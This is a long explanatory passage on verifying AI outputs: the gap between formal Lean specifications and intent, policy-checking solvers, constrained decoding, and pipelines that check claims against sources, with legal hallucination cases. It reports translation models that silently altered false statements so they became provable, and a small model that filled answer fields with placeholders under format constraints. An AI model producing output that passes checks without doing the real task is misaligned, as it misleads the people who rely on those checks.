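A specification is an exact statement of what an output must satisfy. The proof checker establishes that a proof fits its specification, but not that the specification matches what anyone wanted. Keles (2026) remarks in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that the phrase doesn't give him much confidence in a system.

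In *The proof is in the spec*, published by the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) separate the question of whether the formal model matches the real program from the question of whether the theorem expresses what people want the program to do. They start from a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a software kit's code into Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

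Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But Claude had written its own Lean version of the code, so a proof about that version applies only to Claude's interpretation of the code. If the translation leaves out what happens after an error, the proof will succeed, but the original code may still fail.

Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models write formal descriptions of existing software. When its researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement, Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the underlying algorithm. This passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, the descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

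The other gap, between the theorem and the intention, can result from one small detail. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave a model called Kimina a deliberately false piece of reasoning to translate into Lean: 3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation declares x to be a natural number, which makes the false claim provable. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean would therefore be correct to accept a proof that the answer is 51, or a proof that it is 52.

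A system can catch this mistake by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If the prover succeeds, the theorem doesn't apply to any real case. This test doesn't detect a theorem whose assumptions are consistent but which is weaker than intended or about something else.

Cornish and colleagues found that every specially trained translation model they tested silently altered some false statements when translating them. The models that were best at translating true statements did this most. A plausible reason is that training on true statements rewards a model for producing something provable. This is a serious fault in a checker, because false statements are the ones it needs to translate accurately.

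Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The translated statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time, so at least three in ten of those that compiled meant something different. In a third study, models wrote specifications for programs in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges caught three quarters of these failures and missed the rest.

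The successes of 2026 mostly avoided the problem because people had already written the specification. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Mathlib's version takes a line or so of Lean on top of the library's definitions. A few experts could therefore examine the statement closely, though nobody could read 17 million lines of proof. The 123 libraries already had fuzz tests, which record what their developers considered a failure. A company that wants to verify its payroll program usually has no specification, and to write one, the company would have to decide what should happen in cases nobody has thought about.

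Even with a good specification, a reader has to trust more than the proof itself. For Lean proofs about SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation lists what else must be trusted: the official description of the processor's instructions, the tools that convert this description and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements with their assumptions. When a verified program runs in Lean, the reader also has to trust the runtime, the software that executes it. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a zlib program that came with a Lean proof of correctness. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. The theorem about zlib was still true because it didn't cover the runtime.

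Tolmach and Klaus suggest two ways to check that a formal model matches a program. Developers can replace the language model with a mechanical translator, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. They can also run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Anthropic and Theorem did with their Python interpreter. This comparison takes little effort and catches some errors, but it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

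### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no provable answer, but written rules determine the answers to some, such as whether an employee qualifies for leave or a customer for a refund. Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks for these cases.

To set up the checker, a customer uploads a policy document, and a language model translates it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. Each time the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims, and a logic solver compares these with the rules.

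Suppose a policy says that employees may take parental leave if they work full time and have been with the company for at least 12 months. The formal rule could be

leave ↔ (full-time and months ≥ 12)

where ↔ means that the two sides are either both true or both false. An employee writes that she has worked full time for nine months, and the chatbot tells her that she can take leave. The premises are full-time = true and months = 9, and the claim is leave = true.

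The solver looks for a situation in which the rule, the premises and the claim are all true. It finds none here, so the answer contradicts the policy. To confirm an answer, the solver looks for a situation in which the rule and premises are true but the claim is false. If none exists, the answer must be right under the policy. If an employee with 14 months' service doesn't say whether she works full time, the solver finds situations of both kinds. It then reports that the answer depends on something she hasn't mentioned, and the chatbot can ask her.

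The solver is as reliable as a proof checker, but the translation is not. The policy in the example uses the word "if", which a model could reasonably translate as a one-way rule that anyone who meets the conditions may take leave. That rule doesn't cover people who don't meet them. The solver would then report that leave after nine months is possible, and the wrong answer would no longer contradict the translated policy.

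Amazon's tool reduces this risk by translating each answer several times and comparing the results. If the translations differ too much, it reports that the text is ambiguous and gives no verdict, which is what a sober system should do. Comparing translations catches random errors better than a misreading they all share. By default the tool only reports its findings, so the whole system is sober only if the customer's software withholds the answers that fail.

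When Amazon made the tool generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Bayless and colleagues at Amazon report a "soundness" above 99%, which means their system very rarely certified an invalid statement as valid. Both figures come from Amazon, and "up to" describes a best case. The soundness figure doesn't account for correct answers that the system failed to certify.

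The word "soundness" means less here than it does for Lean. Lean's kernel is designed never to accept an invalid proof, while 99% is an average over a set of test questions. A company might see a lower figure if its policy has more exceptions or its customers' questions are less clear than those in the test. For a question about parental leave, this may still be far better than no check. The result also depends on what the employee says, so the tool will certify a wrong answer if she miscounts her months.

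### Correct proofs that people don't understand

When mathematicians could check a proof only by reading it, confirming it usually meant understanding it. Now a proof can be certain before anyone can explain it, and the clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis. Five days after the release, Radar Digital reported in the headline of *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof, and wrote that they look forward to work explaining its new ideas.

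The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is further along. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case in August, read the full proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition for experts.

The certificate is enough for deciding whether to believe a theorem, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere and to see why a result is true. Understanding also helps with the specification gap, since someone who knows why a theorem holds is more likely to notice that its formal version holds for a trivial reason, as with 3^x = 5.

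Academic conferences have had to respond, because they use papers to judge people as well as results. Explaining its new policies, the program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

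The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty want committees to consider any of a candidate's earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

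## Can rules be enforced while the text is being generated?

A proof checker examines code or a proof only after the model has finished it, so a failed attempt is wasted. A system can enforce other rules the same way, through rejection sampling, which means generating complete texts until one passes. This works well when most texts pass, but if only one in 1,000 does, the system needs an average of 1,000 attempts.

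Constrained decoding applies the rule before each token is chosen. The program sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero, which is called masking, and draws from the remaining tokens.

### Masking with a small grammar

Suppose the legal assistant has to cite US Supreme Court decisions in the standard form, such as "410 U.S. 113", meaning page 113 in volume 410 of the official reports. A grammar defines the permitted texts with a few rewriting rules, in which a vertical bar means "or":

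```
citation → number " U.S. " number
number   → digit | digit number
digit    → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

The assistant has written "41". The model gives "0" a probability of 50%, " F.3d " (a different series of reports) 30%, " U.S. " 10% and a comma 10%. A program called an incremental parser determines that only a digit or " U.S. " can come next, so the system sets the probabilities of " F.3d " and the comma to zero. It then divides the remaining two by their total, 0.6, which gives 83% for "0" and 17% for " U.S. ". The system also blocks the token that ends the text until the citation is complete.

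*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that this works with any model that generates one token at a time, as long as all the next-token probabilities are available. Companies that sell access to their models usually keep those probabilities private, but some have built masking into their own services.

Masking enforces a rule whatever the model proposes. An ordinary checker can't do this, because it rejects every unfinished citation. The parser has to determine whether the text so far can still become a valid citation.

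### From grammar to types

Checking grammar catches few of the mistakes models make in code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by open models were syntax errors. The other 94% broke type rules, which determine what kinds of value each operation accepts.

In one example, a program has stored a number under the name `num`, and CodeLlama 34B, an older coding model, has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs text, not a number. On its own, the model continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. The researchers' system tracks the type of every variable and searches for operations that turn a number into text. It ruled out `, 10)` and allowed `.toString()`, which CodeLlama then used to complete the program correctly.

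The researchers tested six open models on two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote programs from scratch, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Eliminating every syntax error would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The system covers only part of TypeScript, so they used it only to regenerate programs that had failed without it.

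The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by about 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% longer on one set and 52% longer on the other. To limit the slowdown, the system draws a token first and checks only that one. With the smallest model, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

The guarantee applies only to programs that the model finishes. In one case, the system stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number, which has no such operation. CodeLlama wrote `.toString()` instead, then kept adding legal text operations until it ran out of time or space without finishing the program.

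### Why masking distorts the result

Masking checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a text can begin with A or B, and the model gives A 60% and B 40%. Without masking, 10% of the texts beginning with A and 90% of those beginning with B would obey the rule. Of 100 such texts, 6 would be valid and begin with A, and 36 would be valid and begin with B, so A should begin 6 of the 42 valid texts, or about 14%. With masking, the model still picks A 60% of the time, because A can lead to a valid text, and is then forced into endings that it would rarely have produced.

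Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct calculation. The probability of choosing the next token w after the text s should be proportional to

P(w given s) × c(s followed by w)

where c is the chance that the model, continuing freely from that point, would produce a valid text. Here c is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending exists. An exact value would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a neural network.

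The researchers asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, but after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000. Every string now followed the grammar, but only 30% ended in 1 as requested. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar to show the size of the effect. If a model gives all 17 valid strings the same probability, 00000 should appear one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

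### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c with each text it generates. It records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers c for the openings that led to that step. After generating 00000 once, it lowers c for strings beginning with 0 from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion, because without the mask the model would almost never have stopped after five zeros. The next string is then almost certain to begin with 1.

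With enough samples, ASAp reaches the correct probabilities, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Those probabilities help only if the model favours right answers. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were right, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking got 363 right and ASAp got 69.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a compromise between masking, which replaces only the token that breaks the rule, and ASAp, which goes back to the beginning. The compromise usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain.

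A different approach is to develop several texts at once and drop the unpromising ones. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed this for language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended it to checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. Their system starts with ten empty texts of equal weight and repeats three steps until all ten have ended:

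1. Extend each text by one token, using masking.
2. Multiply each text's weight by the total probability that the allowed tokens had before masking. Then adjust the weight for any slower check, such as running the unfinished program to see if it crashes. A text that fails such a check outright gets a weight of zero.
3. Draw ten texts from the current ten, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make the weights equal again. Promising texts are likely to be copied, and poor ones to disappear. The system skips this step while the weights are still fairly even.

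In the example with A and B, about six of the ten texts begin with A and four with B. Suppose the rule takes effect at the second token, so the allowed tokens have a total probability of 10% after A and 90% after B. The texts beginning with A then have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the others 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. A's share is 0.6/4.2, or 14%, which is correct. If the rule took effect hundreds of tokens later, the system would use most of its computation on texts beginning with A before the rule reduced their weight.

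Most of the extra computation comes from generating ten texts instead of one. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tasks. The researchers used no grammar for the Python task because the model already wrote grammatical Python.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Masking with corrected weights | Full method |
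|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal in formal language | 6.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 41.9 |
| Writing database queries | 53.1 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Python code for data science | 21.3 | – | – | 40.7 |

Correcting the weights made a modest difference on the database queries and almost none on the planning task. The big gain in planning came from a slower check that simulated the plan in the problem and compared the outcome with the goal the model had written. The distortion is real, but correcting it mattered less on these tasks than checking something relevant.

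Developers can also train a model so that the mask has less to correct. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that scores were 9.8 points higher on average with this training than when a model without it was masked and always took the most likely allowed token. On two of the paper's three tasks, the trained model matched or beat Monte Carlo methods that generated ten times as much text.

### Do format rules make models reason worse?

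The most common use of masking is to produce JSON, a format that other software can read, such as `{"reason": "...", "answer": 460}`. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to use formats like this, although classification often improved. One cause was the order of the fields. In a test of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5's JSON mode put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so the model answered before writing any reasoning.

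In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) summarizes the company's argument that the drop came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract the answers. It finds the rebuttal compelling, but concludes from a rerun that structured output can still hurt performance.

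Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic. Their average accuracy was 61.5% when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format by masking raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy a little further, to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

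In the newest study, from October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and format the same and switched only the masking on and off. Masking then generally matched or improved accuracy on open models. The most consistent gains came from rules that exclude impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the question is about four words. The researchers also prove that masking can't make a permitted answer less likely:

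P(answer with masking) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here Z₁ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on to the last step, T. None of these can exceed 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability.

This is consistent with the work on distortion. Suppose that in the example with A and B, the right answers are the valid texts that begin with B. The model produces a right answer 36% of the time when it writes freely, 40% with masking, and 86% with correct weights. Masking helps, but much less than correct weights do. The proof also assumes that the rule permits the right answer and that the model has already finished reasoning. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, accuracy can rise or fall.

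Complicated formats can hurt even fairly strong models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, prompted models to answer in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with the form as without it (88.7% against 89.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers hit the length limit. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven answers. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku 4.5, but their forms were much simpler.

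The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), masking starts when the model produces a trigger token. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had the model write a free draft and then a masked version based on it, which raised a very small model's score on school maths from 15.2% to 39.0%. They blame masking itself for the original low score, but a draft also lets the model work through the problem before answering, which would also explain the improvement. *CRANE* (2025) supports the need for such working with a theoretical argument that a very restrictive grammar limits which problems a model can solve.

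### Well-formed and wrong

Enforcing a rule about an output's form does not guarantee that its content is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the typical failure "wrong answer, valid schema". Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. When masking forced it to use XML, another data format, its maths score fell by 59 points. It had begun filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

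The citation grammar has the same weakness. It accepts "999 U.S. 1", although the official reports have no volume 999. A designer could replace the grammar with a list of every real citation, and the assistant could then cite only decisions that exist. A check against sources would still be needed to establish whether a decision supports the assistant's claim. The list could even make errors harder to notice, because a model that began to invent a citation would end up citing a real decision about something else.

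Masking also doesn't let a model abstain unless the designer adds an option such as "no citation found" to the grammar. Without that option, a model required to give a citation has to produce one even when "I don't know" was its most likely response. The system could also monitor how much probability the mask removes. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of 1% before masking, the model would very likely have written something else without the mask, which may be a good reason to stop and ask a person.

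## Can claims about the world be checked against sources?

Someone has to read a source, such as a court decision, newspaper article or medical study, to find out whether it supports a model's claim. Automated fact-checkers try to do this reading, but each step adds its own errors.

### Giving the model the sources first

Many chatbots use sources without checking their answers against them. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program searches the web or a database for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In the Communications of the ACM article *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that this only gives the model more context and doesn't change the model. This helps because a birthday that was missing from the training text may now be in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to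 guess.

But the model can still depart from the passages. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies by several chatbots against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58.3% of ChatGPT's statements and 71.5% of those by PerplexityAI, an early chatbot with a search engine. PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right page. In 13 of the 30 PerplexityAI errors that the researchers examined, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the answer. For example, according to Wikipedia, the baseball player Eric Hacker was a league's pitcher of the week, but PerplexityAI called him pitcher of the year.

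Legal research tools built on RAG had similar trouble. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 legal questions, some with false premises, to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools' rates were 17% to 33% in the article published in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4's rate was 43%, so retrieval reduced the errors without eliminating them. One tool applied a test for abortion laws from a real case that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

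These tools have changed since, and newer tests measure different things. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which several models answered about 100 legal drafting prompts. The researchers looked up the resulting 8,000-plus citations in two legal databases. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. If such errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports on a more recent test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up.

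### Five steps of a fact-check

RAG has no veto, so a sober system also has to check the finished answer. Suppose the legal assistant writes: "In *Smith v. Jones* (2019), the court awarded compound interest, and it later extended this to consumer loans." A typical fact-checking pipeline has five steps:

1. **Split** the answer into separate claims, here about the award and the later extension.
2. **Rewrite** each claim to stand alone. "It later extended this to consumer loans" becomes "The court that decided *Smith v. Jones* later allowed compound interest on consumer loans."
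3. **Retrieve** evidence for each claim.
4. **Judge** whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. **Correct or delete** the claims that fail.

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method in 2023 to measure how accurate models are. They split answers into individual facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports.

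A model can raise that score by saying very little. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, therefore also measures how much the answer contains. If it makes T claims, S of them have support, and a reader wants K facts, then

precision = S/T, recall = min(1, S/K)

and the final score, F1@K, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8. If the reader wants 20 facts, its recall is 0.4 and its final score is 0.53. SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, so it could check answers on any subject.

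Later systems mostly try to fix particular steps. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two more recent systems: VeriFact adds missing context to claims, and FaStFact skips searches when it is already confident and reads longer passages when it searches.

### Splitting and rewriting

Splitting an answer into separate claims can omit a claim or add one that isn't in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured both errors on 396 long answers by Microsoft's Copilot. They compared their own method, Claimify, with three earlier ones, using the same model for all four.

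| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information captured | Verdict changes when context is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

VeriScore almost never invented a claim, but it missed nearly half of the information it should have checked. If a system checks only the claims it extracts, any it misses reach the reader unchecked.

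The last column shows how often rewriting part of an answer as a claim removes context that changes the verdict. For example, an answer might say that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, while the extracted claim says only "John Smith supports government regulations." A search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would then reject a true sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and counted how often the verdicts differed. The four methods had this problem about equally often. The researchers were testing their own method, and language models did most of the grading, though people agreed with nearly all of the grades they reviewed.

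Some sentences are too ambiguous to rewrite as claims that can be checked. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both, or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't settle this, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives its model a similar option to stop. Skipping such sentences is sensible for a tool that measures accuracy, but a sober system would also have to withhold them or mark them as unchecked.

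Adding context makes claims longer, and one wrong detail can then cause a mostly correct claim to be rejected. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a claim's core fact from its qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the population is the core fact, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the system can reject the year and keep the rest. On a set of answers about varied and often abstract subjects, two language models judged that about 98% of TriQua's claims followed from the text and about 95% could be understood on their own.

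### Finding evidence and judging it

The typical retrieval error is finding nothing about a true claim, which VeriScore then labels the same way as a false one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked a set of biographies first against web searches and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote at length, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web searches had supported. Whether a claim counts as an error therefore depends heavily on which source the system searches.

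A better checker can't make up for missing evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out that a checker at the end of a pipeline can reject a claim or change its rating, but can't add a passage that an earlier step failed to select.

Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, to measure errors at the judging step. Where the two agreed with each other, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. In proof-checking terms, it was close to sound but far from complete. The two people agreed on only 78% of the claims, so part of the difficulty is that "supported" has no exact meaning in ordinary language.

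VeriScore also counts true statements that don't answer the question. When the researchers removed those, the share of supported claims from the models that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. These figures are upper bounds, because the filter also removed many relevant claims.

Published accuracy figures can make such checkers look more reliable than this. Min and colleagues' automated version of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human result for a model's average over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. TriQua's estimates for single biographies were off by about eight points on average. A developer can use the average to compare two models, but a lawyer can't use it to check one doubtful sentence.

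Splitting doesn't always help, either. Liu and colleagues used two models to check short claims against supplied evidence. Judging each claim whole scored 86.2 out of 100 with one model and 87.6 with the other. Splitting the claims with TriQua first scored 85.9 and 83.5. One wrongly rejected part is enough to reject the whole claim, so more parts mean more chances for a mistake. Splitting makes more sense for long answers and when each part needs its own search.

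### Correcting or deleting

Deleting rejected claims is simple, but it is only as accurate as the judge that rejects them. In the audited sample, about 35 of every 100 claims VeriScore rejected were supported, so deleting every rejected claim would have removed those too. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. If a checker deletes "according to the seller's own estimate" because it can't find the estimate, the text then presents the seller's figure as fact.

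Correction keeps more of the answer, but the new text needs checking too. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had filed a brief with invented cases, and that their corrected brief contained more of them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side pointed out invented quotations in a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. These are only anecdotes, and lawyers made both corrections, but an automated system could fail the same way if it fixed only what the checker had reported and released the text without rechecking it.

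### Mistakes that reached courts and newspapers

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which a judge found material invented by AI. Willison counted 116 cases in it in May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

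The growth has slowed. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But the database contains only errors that a court noticed, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that a lawyer misdescribed.

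The retrieval step alone would have caught the most famous failure, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023). *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists ten fabricated decisions in that case, all from ChatGPT. CourtListener, a free legal database, now has a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. The same lookup would probably have caught the imaginary precedent that an English crown prosecutor cited in the High Court in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that traces the precedent to an AI response in a web search.

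Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references and conservatively estimates that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them, although looking up a reference is the easiest check in the pipeline.

In the British immigration case *Munir*, however, Charlotin records one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones. A lookup would have found only the fabricated one. Only the judging step, in which a person or program reads the decision, could have found the other four. It would also have caught the false descriptions in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

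The New York Times made a mistake that would have taken a more exact check to catch. Willison quotes an editors' note from May 2026, in which the newspaper explained that a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had "rendered as a quotation". The newspaper added that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

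Someone could run all five steps on that sentence and still miss the error. A quotation contains two claims, that the person holds a view and that he used these words. If the splitting step keeps only the view, the judge may find plenty of support for it in his speeches. A system should extract the wording as a separate claim and search the speech for an exact match. An ordinary program can do this perfectly, but it can't make most judgments of support that reliably.

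In 2024, Google's AI overview announced a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. Willison found that the details came from a website where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. The summary was faithful to this source, so a judge comparing the two would have accepted it. To avoid the mistake, the system needed to reject the website as evidence at retrieval.

### Deleting claims until the rest is probably right

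None of these checkers guarantees anything about a particular answer. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford showed how to get a statistical guarantee from imperfect scores. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the least certain claims from an answer until the rest has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of being free of errors.

The system first needs a confidence score for every claim. One option is to sample several other answers to the same question and count how many of them support the claim. It also needs a calibration set, a collection of earlier questions and answers in which people have marked each claim as right or wrong. With 99 such answers, the procedure for a 90% guarantee is:

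1. For each answer, find the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim with that score or less would leave the answer free of errors. If it had no false claims, record a zero.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
3. In each new answer, delete every claim whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which claim it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, that claim's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the system deletes every false claim. With n calibration answers and an accepted failure rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), with the place rounded up. A 99.5% guarantee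 from 99 answers would require the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

The argument holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the system delete more. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and a new answer has six claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The system keeps the first three. If only the last claim is false, it has also deleted two true ones. The problem is worst for long answers, because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors are independent, each claim in a 20-claim answer must be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole answer to be right 90% of the time.

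Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could make 80% to 90% of answers free of errors while keeping most of the original text. This is useful, though a lawyer would probably not accept an error in one answer out of ten.

The assumption that new questions resemble the old ones matters more in practice. If the law firm calibrates its assistant on contract disputes and clients start asking about immigration, the 90% figure no longer applies. The figure is also an average over all questions, so the assistant could be right 99% of the time on common questions and 60% on rare ones. An answer with every claim removed contains no errors, so empty answers can make up part of the 90%. The system should tell the user when it has removed every claim.

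### What sources can't settle

The people who label a calibration set have to consult sources too, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those sources. Min and colleagues state that FActScore assumes a source that doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumption mostly holds there, but they still found a Wikipedia page whose text credited the film *Kick* with various awards for its debut director, while a table listed only one.

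Sources also go out of date. The overturned abortion case in the Stanford study was a real decision that had supported the tool's answer until 2022. Lawyers use services called citators to check whether a decision is still good law. Most other fields have nothing so thorough, so a checker has to compare dates itself. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a claim as supported only if the evidence covers the same period. Unlike VeriScore, it also has separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the evidence is insufficient.

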